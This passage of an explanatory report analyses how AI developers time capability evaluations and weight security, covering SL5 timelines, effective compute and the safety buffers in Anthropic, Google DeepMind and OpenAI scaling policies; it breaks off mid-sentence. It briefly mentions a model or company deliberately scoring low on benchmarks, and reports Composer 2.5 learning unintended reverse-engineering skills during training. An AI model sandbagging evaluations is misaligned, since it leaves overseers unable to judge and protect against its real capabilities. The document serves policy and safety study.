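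Later estimates for SL5 have not become much shorter. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a write-up of a talk, estimated that the necessary research and development would take perhaps five years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, wrote that if US security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do so. He proposed a national programme of two to three years to develop the necessary tools. Full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars on top of that. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, estimated that most leading developers were only finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Companies don't publish such information, so this was one informed person's guess.

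Since then, much of the effort has gone into doing the slow parts in advance. The SL5 Task Force (2026), a non-profit group that works across the industry, wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on what a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware purchases and staff skills. Standards for the lower levels are also recent. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop on data centre security at NIST (2026), the US standards institute, included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 standard. The task force thinks that, if nothing changes, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

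Secure facilities for models that already exist might be quicker. Nevo suggested small prototype centres that could run models but not pretrain them, and that could house a model in an emergency if its danger became clear only after training. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a detailed design for SL5 centres of this kind. These centres would help with a finished model that tests had shown to be dangerous, but would not protect the checkpoints a developer produces while pretraining elsewhere.

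A developer can also take temporary measures. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to move dangerous weights to an isolated, single-purpose network, and required it to pause training of any equally capable model until the stronger standard was in place. This shortens the delay considerably, but the company still has to know that the weights are dangerous before it moves them. OpenAI added some protections only after learning that a model was dangerous. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists encrypted checkpoints among the measures the company introduced in response to Astra's "Critical" rating.

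Protection can fall short even after the test results are known. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reported that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without the company's safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe that such states were prioritizing this. It released the model in a form with extra filters, which a copy of the weights would not include, and was still developing its protections against this kind of attacker.

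### A worked example

Suppose that a developer spends 100 days on pretraining and 30 on post-training, and then takes 30 days to test the finished model. The result arrives on day 160. Weights saved on day d have existed for

160 − d

days by then. If the result shows that the model needs stronger protection, and the developer starts building it only at that point, the protection arrives U days later. The same weights have then gone without it for

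160 + U − d

days. The table gives both figures, with U set at six months (180 days), which is the SL5 Task Force's goal for a developer that has prepared in advance, and at a year.

| Weights | Day saved | Days without a result | Days without stronger protection, if it takes six months | If it takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 0 | 160 | 340 | 525 |
| Halfway through pretraining | 50 | 110 | 290 | 475 |
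| Base model | 100 | 60 | 240 | 425 |
| Finished model | 130 | 30 | 210 | 395 |

Some version of the weights exists without test results throughout the 160 days. The early checkpoints are worth little to most thieves, so the 60 days after pretraining ends are a fairer measure of the timing gap. A capable thief who stole a base model like DeepSeek's on day 100 could finish training it in 12 days on the hardware DeepSeek describes. The thief would then have a working model on day 112, 48 days before the developer learned how dangerous it was. A larger model would take the thief longer.

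The developer could shorten the gap by testing sooner. If it ran the human trials on a helpful-only snapshot from day 120, as Anthropic did with an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5, it would have the result on day 150, 20 days after finishing the model instead of 30. It would then be assuming that the last ten days of training added little. A test that began on day 70 would finish just as pretraining ended. If it found a dangerous ability, the developer would have the warning 60 days earlier than a test of the finished model would give it. If it found nothing, the developer would have reassurance about the day-70 model but would not know what 30 more days of pretraining and all of post-training might add.

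Earlier testing helps less with security, because security measures take longer to put in place than the whole project lasts. If protection takes six months to set up and must be ready when the base model appears on day 100, the developer has to decide on it 80 days before pretraining begins. If it takes a year, the developer has to decide 265 days before. The model has no weights to test at that point, so the developer can rely only on its earlier models and a forecast.

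## Effective compute and how well it tracks dangerous capability

Long before a full evaluation is over, a developer can use measurements from training, such as how well the model predicts text it has never seen, to estimate how far it has advanced beyond the last model tested. Several companies measured that advance in effective compute and promised new tests once effective compute had grown by a set factor, such as 4x at Anthropic in 2023 and 6x at Google DeepMind in 2024. Such a promise protects the weights only if effective compute rises roughly in step with the abilities that make a stolen model dangerous.

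### Operations multiplied by better methods

Ordinary training compute is the number of arithmetic operations chips perform during training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that speed, a thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

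A count of operations leaves out how well the developer used them. Better architectures and training algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations as time goes on. Effective compute corrects for this:

E = C × A

Here C is the physical training computation and A is the gain from better methods, measured as how many times as much computation the older methods would have needed for the same result.

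In a footnote to the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic gives the example of training computation growing threefold while new methods make each operation three times as productive, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9x. Counting only operations would give 3x. Anthropic uses the example to explain a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which is part of its definition of a dangerous level of automated research. If one year's progress is 9x, two years of progress in one year is 9 × 9 = 81x.

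Nobody can observe A directly. Developers measure a model's performance, infer E from it, and divide by C to find A, so the result depends on which kind of performance they measure.

### Three definitions

In 2023, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the computation it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning. It planned to monitor this by tracking how capabilities grew with scale, for example using cross-entropy loss on a test set. This loss is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent, and a loss of 1.8 means about 16.5 per cent.

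In 2024, Google DeepMind described effective compute as a single figure that combines model size, dataset size, computation and algorithmic progress using scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it. Google DeepMind roughly estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute would go with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Training computation is about proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so if a developer uses 6x the computation and raises both by the same factor, the model becomes √6 ≈ 2.4 times as large. If better methods supply 1.5x of the 6x, computation grows only fourfold and the model doubles in size.

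By 2025, Anthropic had moved from measuring effective compute by loss on general text towards measuring it by performance on the subjects that worried the company. A K-fold increase meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training computation. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure altogether.

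| Policy | What the developer measures | How it handles gains after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Growth in capabilities with scale, for example through loss on a test set | Includes fine-tuning in the definition, and also repeats its tests every three months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | One figure from scaling laws | Counts three months of fine-tuning progress separately |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A pretrained model's performance on a weighted mix of relevant datasets | Counts six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work separately |

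All three policies track calendar time as well as compute. Anthropic explained in 2025 that it included calendar time because it had no sufficiently precise metric for the effect of fine-tuning and elicitation methods.

### Turning a score into a compute multiple

Suppose that a developer has fully tested one model and wants to know how far a new one has moved beyond it. Staff first train a series of smaller models with the old method, using a different amount of computation for each, and record the loss on the same held-out text. They then fit a curve, typically of the form

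L(C) = M + a(C/C₀)^(−b)

where C₀ is the computation used for the tested model, M is the loss that the curve approaches but never reaches, and a and b set its height and steepness. Take M = 1.6, a = 0.4 and b = 0.25, which are made-up values. The old method would then give these results:

| Computation, relative to the tested model | Loss with the old method |
|---|---|
| 1x | 2.00 |
| 3x | 1.90 |
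| 9x | 1.83 |
| 27x | 1.78 |
| 81x | 1.73 |

Next, staff measure the new model on the same text. Say that it used three times the computation of the old one and has a loss of 1.83. The old method would have reached only 1.90 with that much computation, and would have needed 9x to reach 1.83. The new model is therefore 9x ahead in effective compute. Dividing by the 3x increase in physical computation leaves a factor of 3 for better methods. Staff can skip the table and solve the curve for the multiple:

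K = (a / (L − M))^(1/b)

Small errors in the loss become large errors in K. For example, a measured loss of 1.84 would give a K of 7.7x, while 1.82 would give 10.9x. The developer also has to trust the curve beyond the largest model it trained with the old method, since nobody would pay for a full-sized run of an outdated method to check it.

Benchmark scores need a different curve, because they start near the level of guessing and flatten out at the top. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of thousands of models on six benchmarks. They wanted to predict the score that a given amount of pretraining computation makes attainable after good post-training, but the same curve also works in reverse. If s is the lowest score on the curve, h its height and v its steepness for each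 tenfold rise in computation, then a rise from score S₁ to score S₂ corresponds to

K = 10^((q₂ − q₁)/v), where q = ln((S − s)/(s + h − S))

With made-up values of s = 0, h = 0.8 and v = 1.5, a rise from 40 to 42 per cent corresponds to about 1.2x the effective compute, while a rise from 76 to 78 per cent, close to the ceiling of 80, corresponds to 3x. The same two-point rise can therefore be a small step or most of the way to the next round of tests. A score at the ceiling can't be converted into effective compute. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, for example, showed only a minimum for its ability.

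Mixing datasets, as Anthropic planned in 2025, also requires choosing how to weight them. For a model that is 16x ahead on coding and 2x ahead on science, a geometric mean with equal weights gives 5.7x, but giving science three quarters of the weight lowers the result to 3.4x. Under a rule that requires tests after 4x, only the equal weighting would trigger them.

### Why developers chose it over counting operations

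Effective compute is a quick way to decide when a checkpoint is worth a full evaluation, because a developer can measure a model's loss at any checkpoint in minutes, without experts, helpful-only versions or trials with people.

Effective compute also lets a company compare a run in progress with a model it already considers dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 rule on pausing the training of equally capable models relied on this comparison, defining "comparable or greater capabilities" as 1x or more in effective compute. A count of operations would not work here, because a new method could reach the dangerous model's level with a third of the computation.

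Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for use inside companies but advise against writing it into law until there is a standard way to measure it. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it afterwards without learning trade secrets. Developers can forecast effective compute from small experiments with a new method, but Heim and Koessler consider these forecasts still highly unreliable. Publishing a model's effective compute could also reveal how much a company's methods have improved. Researchers also disagree on which measure of performance to use and when to apply it. Heim and Koessler think effective compute could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, built from a standard basket of tests.

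Effective compute is easy to measure because it doesn't measure danger directly. Heim and Koessler note that it tracks risk only as well as the score used to calculate it. If a developer uses loss, effective compute is about as informative as a count of operations, although its name may suggest more. If the developer uses a benchmark, it is closer to real ability, but benchmark scores can jump without warning, and a company or a model can deliberately score low.

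### The dispute over abrupt gains

Loss falls smoothly as models grow. Researchers have disputed whether dangerous abilities rise as smoothly since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller models lack. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their account of tasks on which models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, then improve sharply. The examples included multi-step, arithmetic-like reasoning, translation from a few examples and some coding tasks. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, cites a list of 137 such abilities. Also in 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued that overall performance is predictable but performance on a specific task can change abruptly.

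In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per token, that rises to 11 per cent, at 90 to 35 per cent, and at 97 to 74 per cent. The model's accuracy per token improves steadily, but its score on whole answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces this finding with two charts of the same models, one showing sharp jumps in exact-match scores and the other a smooth curve.

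This is only partly reassuring for someone trying to protect weights. Many dangerous tasks resemble the ten-token answer, because a person following instructions for a weapon fails if any essential step is wrong. The abrupt score may then be the one that matters, and steady progress on the separate steps could still produce a sudden change in danger. Schaeffer's argument implies that a developer can get earlier warning by measuring those steps, provided it knows how they combine.

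Later experiments found jumps in the smooth measure too, at least within single training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open models with checkpoints from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ten copies of each that differed only in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model ranked the correct token most likely.

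The ten copies of each model size learned the task at different times, and some of the smaller models' copies never learned it. All ten copies of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so a jump in the second half would occur while training compute increased by less than 2 per cent.

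Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. The model solved the task once several heads had learned which tokens to use. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, that checkpoint could do most of the task too. It already had much of what it needed, but no test of its answers would have shown this.

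The models are tiny and the tasks trivial, so these results provide little direct evidence about biology or hacking. But they show how a smooth average can hide sudden changes. A benchmark with thousands of questions adds up many small jumps that happen at different times, so the total rises gradually. Developers calculate effective compute from a broad score of this kind, so it can be quite predictable even when the arrival of any one skill is not. Larger models learned these easy tasks reliably, but a leading model will presumably be only just able to learn some harder skills.

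*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) found that falling loss did not bring equal gains in every domain. Larger models did not improve on its knowledge tests the way they did on procedural tasks, and the paper suggests that some abilities may never appear in autoregressive models at any scale. A rise in effective compute based on loss would overstate progress in such a domain.

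Zhang and colleagues offer the best evidence, from a broad set of real models, that scale predicts specific scores. They fitted a curve to models from one period and tested whether it held for models from the next. The curve marks the score that 98 per cent of models should stay below at a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of that target. On mathematics the share fell further short because newer models kept exceeding the curve.

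This means that better methods added little effective compute on the science questions and a good deal on mathematics, so the same model can be far ahead on one subject and level on another. The kind of knowledge needed for a biological weapon may therefore be easier to forecast from computation than reasoning is. But the test was fairly lenient. The curve counts as accurate even if two or four models in a hundred lie above it, and those are the models a security team would most want to know about. A flat line that ignored computation had an average error of only 3.6 points on later models, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

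Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with fully trained ones. Base models already scored close to the best post-trained results on knowledge tests. They scored well below them on mathematics and following instructions, where a base model trained with more computation often did worse than one trained with less. A developer who estimates effective compute from a base model's benchmark scores could therefore get a lower estimate even as the model's potential increases.

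### Gains that come after pretraining

Effective compute was designed when nearly all of a model's training happened in pretraining. According to a 2025 post by Epoch AI, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act. More pretraining reliably produced a better model, so compute could stand in for capability.

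Even then, post-training improved models more than its share of compute suggested. Heim and Koessler say it usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and the highest figure they knew of for a language model was 14 per cent. But they cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. The upper estimate exceeds the increase that would have required new tests under either company's rule.

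Reinforcement learning made the mismatch much larger. The 2025 post compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a difficult version of GPQA and 50 per cent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4o, though Epoch AI is not certain that o1 was built on that model. Epoch AI judges that spending the same computation on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

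The newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. If that is right, a measure of effective compute taken during pretraining would have stayed at 1x throughout, since there was no new pretraining. A test of loss on ordinary text would also have missed most of that progress, because reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to predict ordinary text.

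Cursor, which makes a coding tool, went further with Composer 1.5, launched in February 2026 (TestingCatalog, *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks*, 2026). The company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. According to Digital Applied, a firm that sells search-engine audits, post-training used more computation than pretraining the base model. That is a second-hand account of Cursor's own claim, but later releases followed the same pattern. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a substantial improvement on Composer 2 from the same starting checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic (artificially generated) training tasks.

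Composer 2.5 learned some things that Cursor did not intend. In tasks where it had to rebuild deleted features, the model recovered one deleted function by working out the format of a leftover cache file. In another case, it decompiled a program into readable code to reconstruct a missing interface. These skills are useful to a hacker, and the model used them during a stage of training that a measure of pretraining compute does not cover.

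*A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) reports that reducing the pretraining loss improved the model's performance after reinforcement learning. Effective compute measured on a base model may therefore indicate how much a developer could gain from post-training, even if it can't show how much the developer has already gained.

Calendar time is a poor substitute for a direct measure. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, it would grow 16- to 100-fold in six months, the interval Anthropic used. Growth that fast cannot last once reinforcement learning takes up most of a company's training chips, but it was happening when Anthropic used that interval.

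Adding post-training computation to the total would not solve the problem either. An operation in reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one in pretraining, and the two stages use chips differently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and that reinforcement learning achieves less, since much of it consists of generating answers. If DeepSeek's chips ran half as efficiently during R1's post-training as during pretraining, its 5.5 per cent in GPU hours would be nearer 3 per cent in operations. Outsiders find even the hours hard to estimate. Epoch AI had put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at a fifth of the pretraining computation, while DeepSeek's own hours come to about 4 per cent.

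### Teachers, synthetic data and discarded runs

Developers can also raise a model's ability with computation that isn't used to update its weights. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to copy a larger teacher. The 2025 post cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly this way. Generating synthetic data also uses computation, as do the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, synthetic data took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining, an unusually large share.

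*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to show how much a narrow count can miss. DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million leaves out the training of R1, which the paper describes as V3's teacher. (This was presumably an early version, since the published R1 was built from V3.) The paper recommends that regulators count teachers, data generation and abandoned versions of a model, but exempt open resources that the developer got for free. That exemption suits a regulator concerned with a company's own spending, but it would be a mistake for a security team, since Composer 2.5 owes much of its ability to an open model that someone else paid to train.

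The missing computation can make up most of the total. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Much of A, the gain from better methods, comes from this work.

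Effective compute has an advantage over counting operations here. A developer who works backwards from a score captures a teacher's contribution without knowing how much compute went into the teacher, as long as the score reflects that contribution. Loss on ordinary text may not reflect it, because a student trained on carefully written synthetic lessons could become much better at solving problems while getting hardly any better at predicting web pages. Scores on coding or science questions would reflect it better, especially after the developer had given the checkpoint some post-training. But the developer would then be doing a large part of the elicitation that makes full evaluations slow, so the measurement would no longer be quick.

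### Computation at the time of use

The same weights can score very differently depending on how they are run. In the 2025 post, OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, with no further training. Systems such as Claude Code make a model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software. Reasoning models also do better when they have more time to think. Epoch AI notes in a discussion of running costs that harder tasks often need many more steps. Reinforcement learning does not seem to fit more of those steps into each pass through the network.

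A developer therefore has to set a budget before it can calculate effective compute. If a model scores 40 per cent with a short answer and 60 per cent after an hour's reasoning, the S-shaped curve used earlier gives a 5.4x difference in effective compute, even though the weights are the same. Heim and Koessler noted a smaller version of this problem in 2024, when the choice was mostly between prompting styles. Comparing two models fairly means giving both the same tools and the same number of tokens, but a thief has no reason to keep to the developer's limit. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a budget that looks generous when the developer runs its tests may be cheap for whoever holds the weights a year later.

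## Testing at fixed multiples of effective compute, with a safety buffer

A developer that can't finish a full evaluation before a model's weights exist can still try to make sure its untested weights are not yet dangerous. Anthropic built its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* around this idea in September 2023. The company would test often, using tests that triggered early, so that it could stop training before a model reached the capability threshold. Any weights stolen during testing would then be below the threshold. The plan works only if staff can finish testing before the training run gets through the safety buffer.

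### Anthropic's original rule

Anthropic expected overshoot to be hard to avoid, because developers train models in a few separate sizes, testing partway through a run takes effort, and serious tests are slow. It therefore promised to test its models for the next level of dangerous ability after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. It also promised tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Before each run, staff would forecast the model's abilities, but only to inform executives and the board.

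Anthropic designed the tests to trigger before a model was dangerous and aimed for a safety buffer of 6x. If a model would reach the threshold at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should trigger from 10 units onwards. The buffer was larger than the evaluation interval so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests.

Nobody can easily check that a test triggers at one sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute, because the dangerous model doesn't exist yet. Anthropic tried to build the buffer into its autonomy tests. It listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, including planting a hidden behaviour in an open model and exploiting a flaw in a practice web server. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the warning triggered if it passed half of the tasks.

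Anthropic called the 50 per cent mark a conservative choice that implemented the buffer, but it gave no measurement linking that mark to a factor of six. It also used a 50 per cent score on the same tasks to define the level of autonomy that required ASL-3 protection, so under the written definitions a model that set off the autonomy warning was already at the threshold.

The buffer also had to cover weaknesses in the tests. A half-trained model might score too low, so Anthropic promised to do a quick round of fine-tuning for tests during a run and relied on the buffer to cover any ability this failed to draw out. The same 6x buffer had to allow for growth between tests and for the time the tests took.

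### What happened when a test triggered

Anthropic's response depended on whether stronger protection was ready and on how dangerous the model turned out to be.

| Situation | Promised response |
|---|---|
| Stronger protection is ready | Activate it before training continues |
| Stronger protection is not ready | Pause training and analyse the risk |
| The analysis shows that the test triggered much too early | Write new tests and update the policy, then continue |
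| The analysis shows that the model is close to the threshold | Stay paused until the company has defined the next safety level and put its weight protections in place |
| The model has already passed the threshold | Lock down access to the weights at once, and have senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of security, decide whether to delete them |
| A released model turns out to be more capable than the tests had shown | Stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks |

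Anthropic intended most of these steps to apply while the model was still below the threshold. In that case a pause costs money and delays work, but the stored weights do not yet need stronger protection. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy institute GovAI, reports that the company dropped the pause commitment in 2026.

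If a model had already passed the threshold, the scheme would have failed, and the company's response would come too late to affect any copy already stolen. Anthropic promised to investigate any such failure and promptly change its policy, for example by testing more often.

### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's versions

In May 2024, Google DeepMind described a similar scheme with a wider interval. It aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its "early warning evaluations" were tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level, so the minimum buffer was the same size as the testing interval.

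If a model passed the warning tests before the right protection was ready, Google DeepMind would either pause further development or deployment or add other measures, such as more precise tests. The second option gave it more freedom than Anthropic's automatic pause. Google DeepMind also presented its testing intervals as an aim, while Anthropic committed to its own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a draft from December 2023, used a smaller multiple. OpenAI planned to test continually before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had grown by more than 2x or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It also planned to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, with no safeguards.

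OpenAI relied on forecasts, rather than a defined safety buffer in effective compute, to start the slow security work early. If a model reached "high" risk, or staff forecast that it would, the company had to strengthen its security by the time the model got there. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and predict that a new model will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then has to put protections in place before training can continue to that point. Such a forecast can give far more notice than testing a half-trained model, but it is useful only if it is timely and roughly right.

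| | Interval in effective compute | Calendar limit | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | Three months | 6x |
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | 2x, with continual testing | None | None stated; forecasts instead |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | Three months of fine-tuning progress | At least 6x |

### The worst case

The least helpful moment for a test is just before the model would have triggered it. Let D be the effective compute at which a model reaches the capability threshold, B the safety buffer and k the evaluation interval. The warning tests trigger once the model reaches D/B. Suppose that staff test a model just below that level. Nothing triggers, and the next test comes after another factor of k, at kD/B. The model is then below the threshold by a factor of

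D ÷ (kD/B) = B/k

Anthropic's 6x buffer divided by its 4x testing interval gives a worst-case margin of 1.5x. Google DeepMind's 6x buffer and 6x interval give 1x, so a model could already be at the threshold when a test first triggers. OpenAI's 2x interval with no buffer gives 1/2, so a model could have twice the threshold's effective compute before a scheduled test detected it. OpenAI was relying on continual tests and forecasts to prevent this, because the 2x interval alone would not.

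A developer would usually do better than the worst case. If the trigger point is equally likely to fall anywhere within an interval, measured in multiples, the typical distance left is B/√k, which is 3x for Anthropic and about 2.4x for Google DeepMind. But developers set a buffer because they don't know where the trigger point will fall, and a single bad case is enough for a thief.

These factors also assume that the buffer is 6x and that ability grows steadily with effective compute. If Anthropic's 50 per cent mark corresponded to a buffer of only 3x, the worst case would be 3/4, meaning that the first test to trigger would come when the model was already a third beyond the threshold in effective compute.

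### How many days the buffer gives

A training run from scratch on a fixed number of chips adds the same amount of computation every day. If the methods also stay the same, effective compute is proportional to the number of days since the run began. A model that is B/k below the threshold on day t will reach it on day t × B/k, so the developer has

(B/k − 1) × t

days left. Suppose that Anthropic tests a model on day 10 and just misses the trigger. The next test comes on day 40, when effective compute has grown fourfold, and this time the warning triggers. The model will reach the threshold on day 60, 20 days later.

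But the full evaluation may not be over by then. Anthropic's later target of about a month would put the result on day 70. If training continued in the meantime, the model would be 10 days past the threshold, with about 1.17 times (70/60) the threshold's effective compute. Throughout those 10 days, a thief could steal weights that needed stronger protection. With Google DeepMind's numbers, the model would reach the threshold on day 40 and have 1.75 times that effective compute by day 70.

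The table shows how the margin changes with the interval and with the day on which the test triggers, always with a 6x buffer.

| Day of the first test to trigger | Days left with a 2x interval | With a 4x interval | With a 6x interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 120 | 30 | 0 |

With a 4x interval, a month-long evaluation fits inside the buffer only if the test happens on day 60 or later. To allow for an evaluation that takes T days, the buffer has to be at least

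k × (1 + T/t)

For a 30-day evaluation that starts on day 40, the required buffer is 7x with Anthropic's interval and 10.5x with Google DeepMind's. If the evaluation starts on day 10, Anthropic would need 16x. Faster clusters make this worse, because a run with twice as many chips reaches every level in half the time. The 20 days would become 10, but the human trials in a full evaluation would take just as long.

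If developers pause the run while they test, the buffer only has to be as large as the interval between tests, so a 6x buffer would be just enough for a 6x interval. For a run like DeepSeek-V3's, which used 2,048 GPUs, a 30-day pause would leave about $2.9 million of GPU time idle at $2 per GPU-hour, more than half the reported cost of the whole run. A company could use the GPUs for other work in the meantime, which would reduce the loss, but the model would still be delayed.

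The buffer is more useful between generations of models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the effective compute of pretraining is growing by more than 10x a year. At that rate, it takes about nine months to grow by 6x and about two months to grow by 1.5x. If the last finished model triggered a warning, the developer may have months to prepare before the next model crosses the threshold. If the last model triggered nothing and the next run is much larger, the new run overtakes the old model within days or weeks and may use up the whole buffer before a full evaluation is finished.

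### Equal multiples take unequal times

A run that ends on day N had 1/k of its final effective compute on day N/k. The last factor of k therefore takes up a share of the run equal to

1 − 1/k

If a test falls at the end of a training run, the gap since the previous test is 50 per cent of the run for a factor of 2, 75 per cent for 4 and 83 per cent for 6. In a 100-day run, that previous test would come on day 50, 25 or 17. Tests come closer together early in the run. A 4x rule that calls for tests on days 25 and 100 would also call for one on day 6, unless the developer had already tested a model at that level.

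These figures assume that the last test falls at the end of the run, which may not happen. In a 100-day run that ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested, a 2x rule requires tests on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100, and a 4x rule on days 25 and 100. A 6x rule requires a test only on day 37.5, because the run ends before the next factor of six. The buffer still covers the finished model. If the test on day 37.5 did not trigger, the model was more than 6x below the threshold that day, and it grew by only another 2.7x. But the compute rule would not have required a test of the finished base model, so everyone would be relying on the buffer.

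Anthropic's three-month limit shortens the wait between tests in longer runs. With a 4x interval, the wait after a test on day t is 3t days, which exceeds 90 days if t is more than 30. In a 200-day run, a developer that tested on day 50 would have to test again by day 140 instead of waiting until day 200.

Real training runs don't match the assumptions behind these figures. A developer may add chips partway through, which shortens the margin. A model's ability can also rise faster than the added computation suggests when the learning rate is cut near the end of pretraining, and even more so during reinforcement learning. But a developer that continues training an existing model has more time, because each extra day adds a smaller share to the large amount of computation already used.

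### Better methods use up the buffer

A safety buffer can also shrink while the weights stay the same. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied what they call post-training enhancements, such as teaching a model to use tools, prompting it to reason in steps, or having it write many answers and pick the best. They measured each one by its "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with computation C performs as well with the enhancement as a model trained with C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. The buffer is also a multiple of training computation, so the two can be compared directly.

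"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) found that most of the post-training methods it surveyed improved performance as much as a more than 5x increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than 20x increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, compared with before |
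|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1x |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9x on many tests | None | 10x |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model choose one | More than 26x on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200x |
| Training that second model on feedback about each step | About 8x on a mathematics test | About 0.001% | 1x |
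| Better selection among computer-written programs (AlphaCode) | About 6x on a coding test | About 0.45% | Less than 2x |

If a new method worth a factor of P appears after a test, the worst-case distance to the threshold falls from B/k to

B/(kP)

With Anthropic's numbers and a 5x method, this is 1.5/5 = 0.3, so weights that were 1.5x below the threshold when staff tested them would now be more than 3x above it. Even if a model had only just triggered the warning and still had the full 6x buffer, the method would reduce that buffer to 1.2x.

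Scores on tests show the same thing. For the method of training on feedback about each step, Davidson and colleagues worked from a comparison in which a model with about 200 times as much pretraining computation scored 20 points higher. If each multiplication of computation adds the same number of points, a 6x buffer is worth

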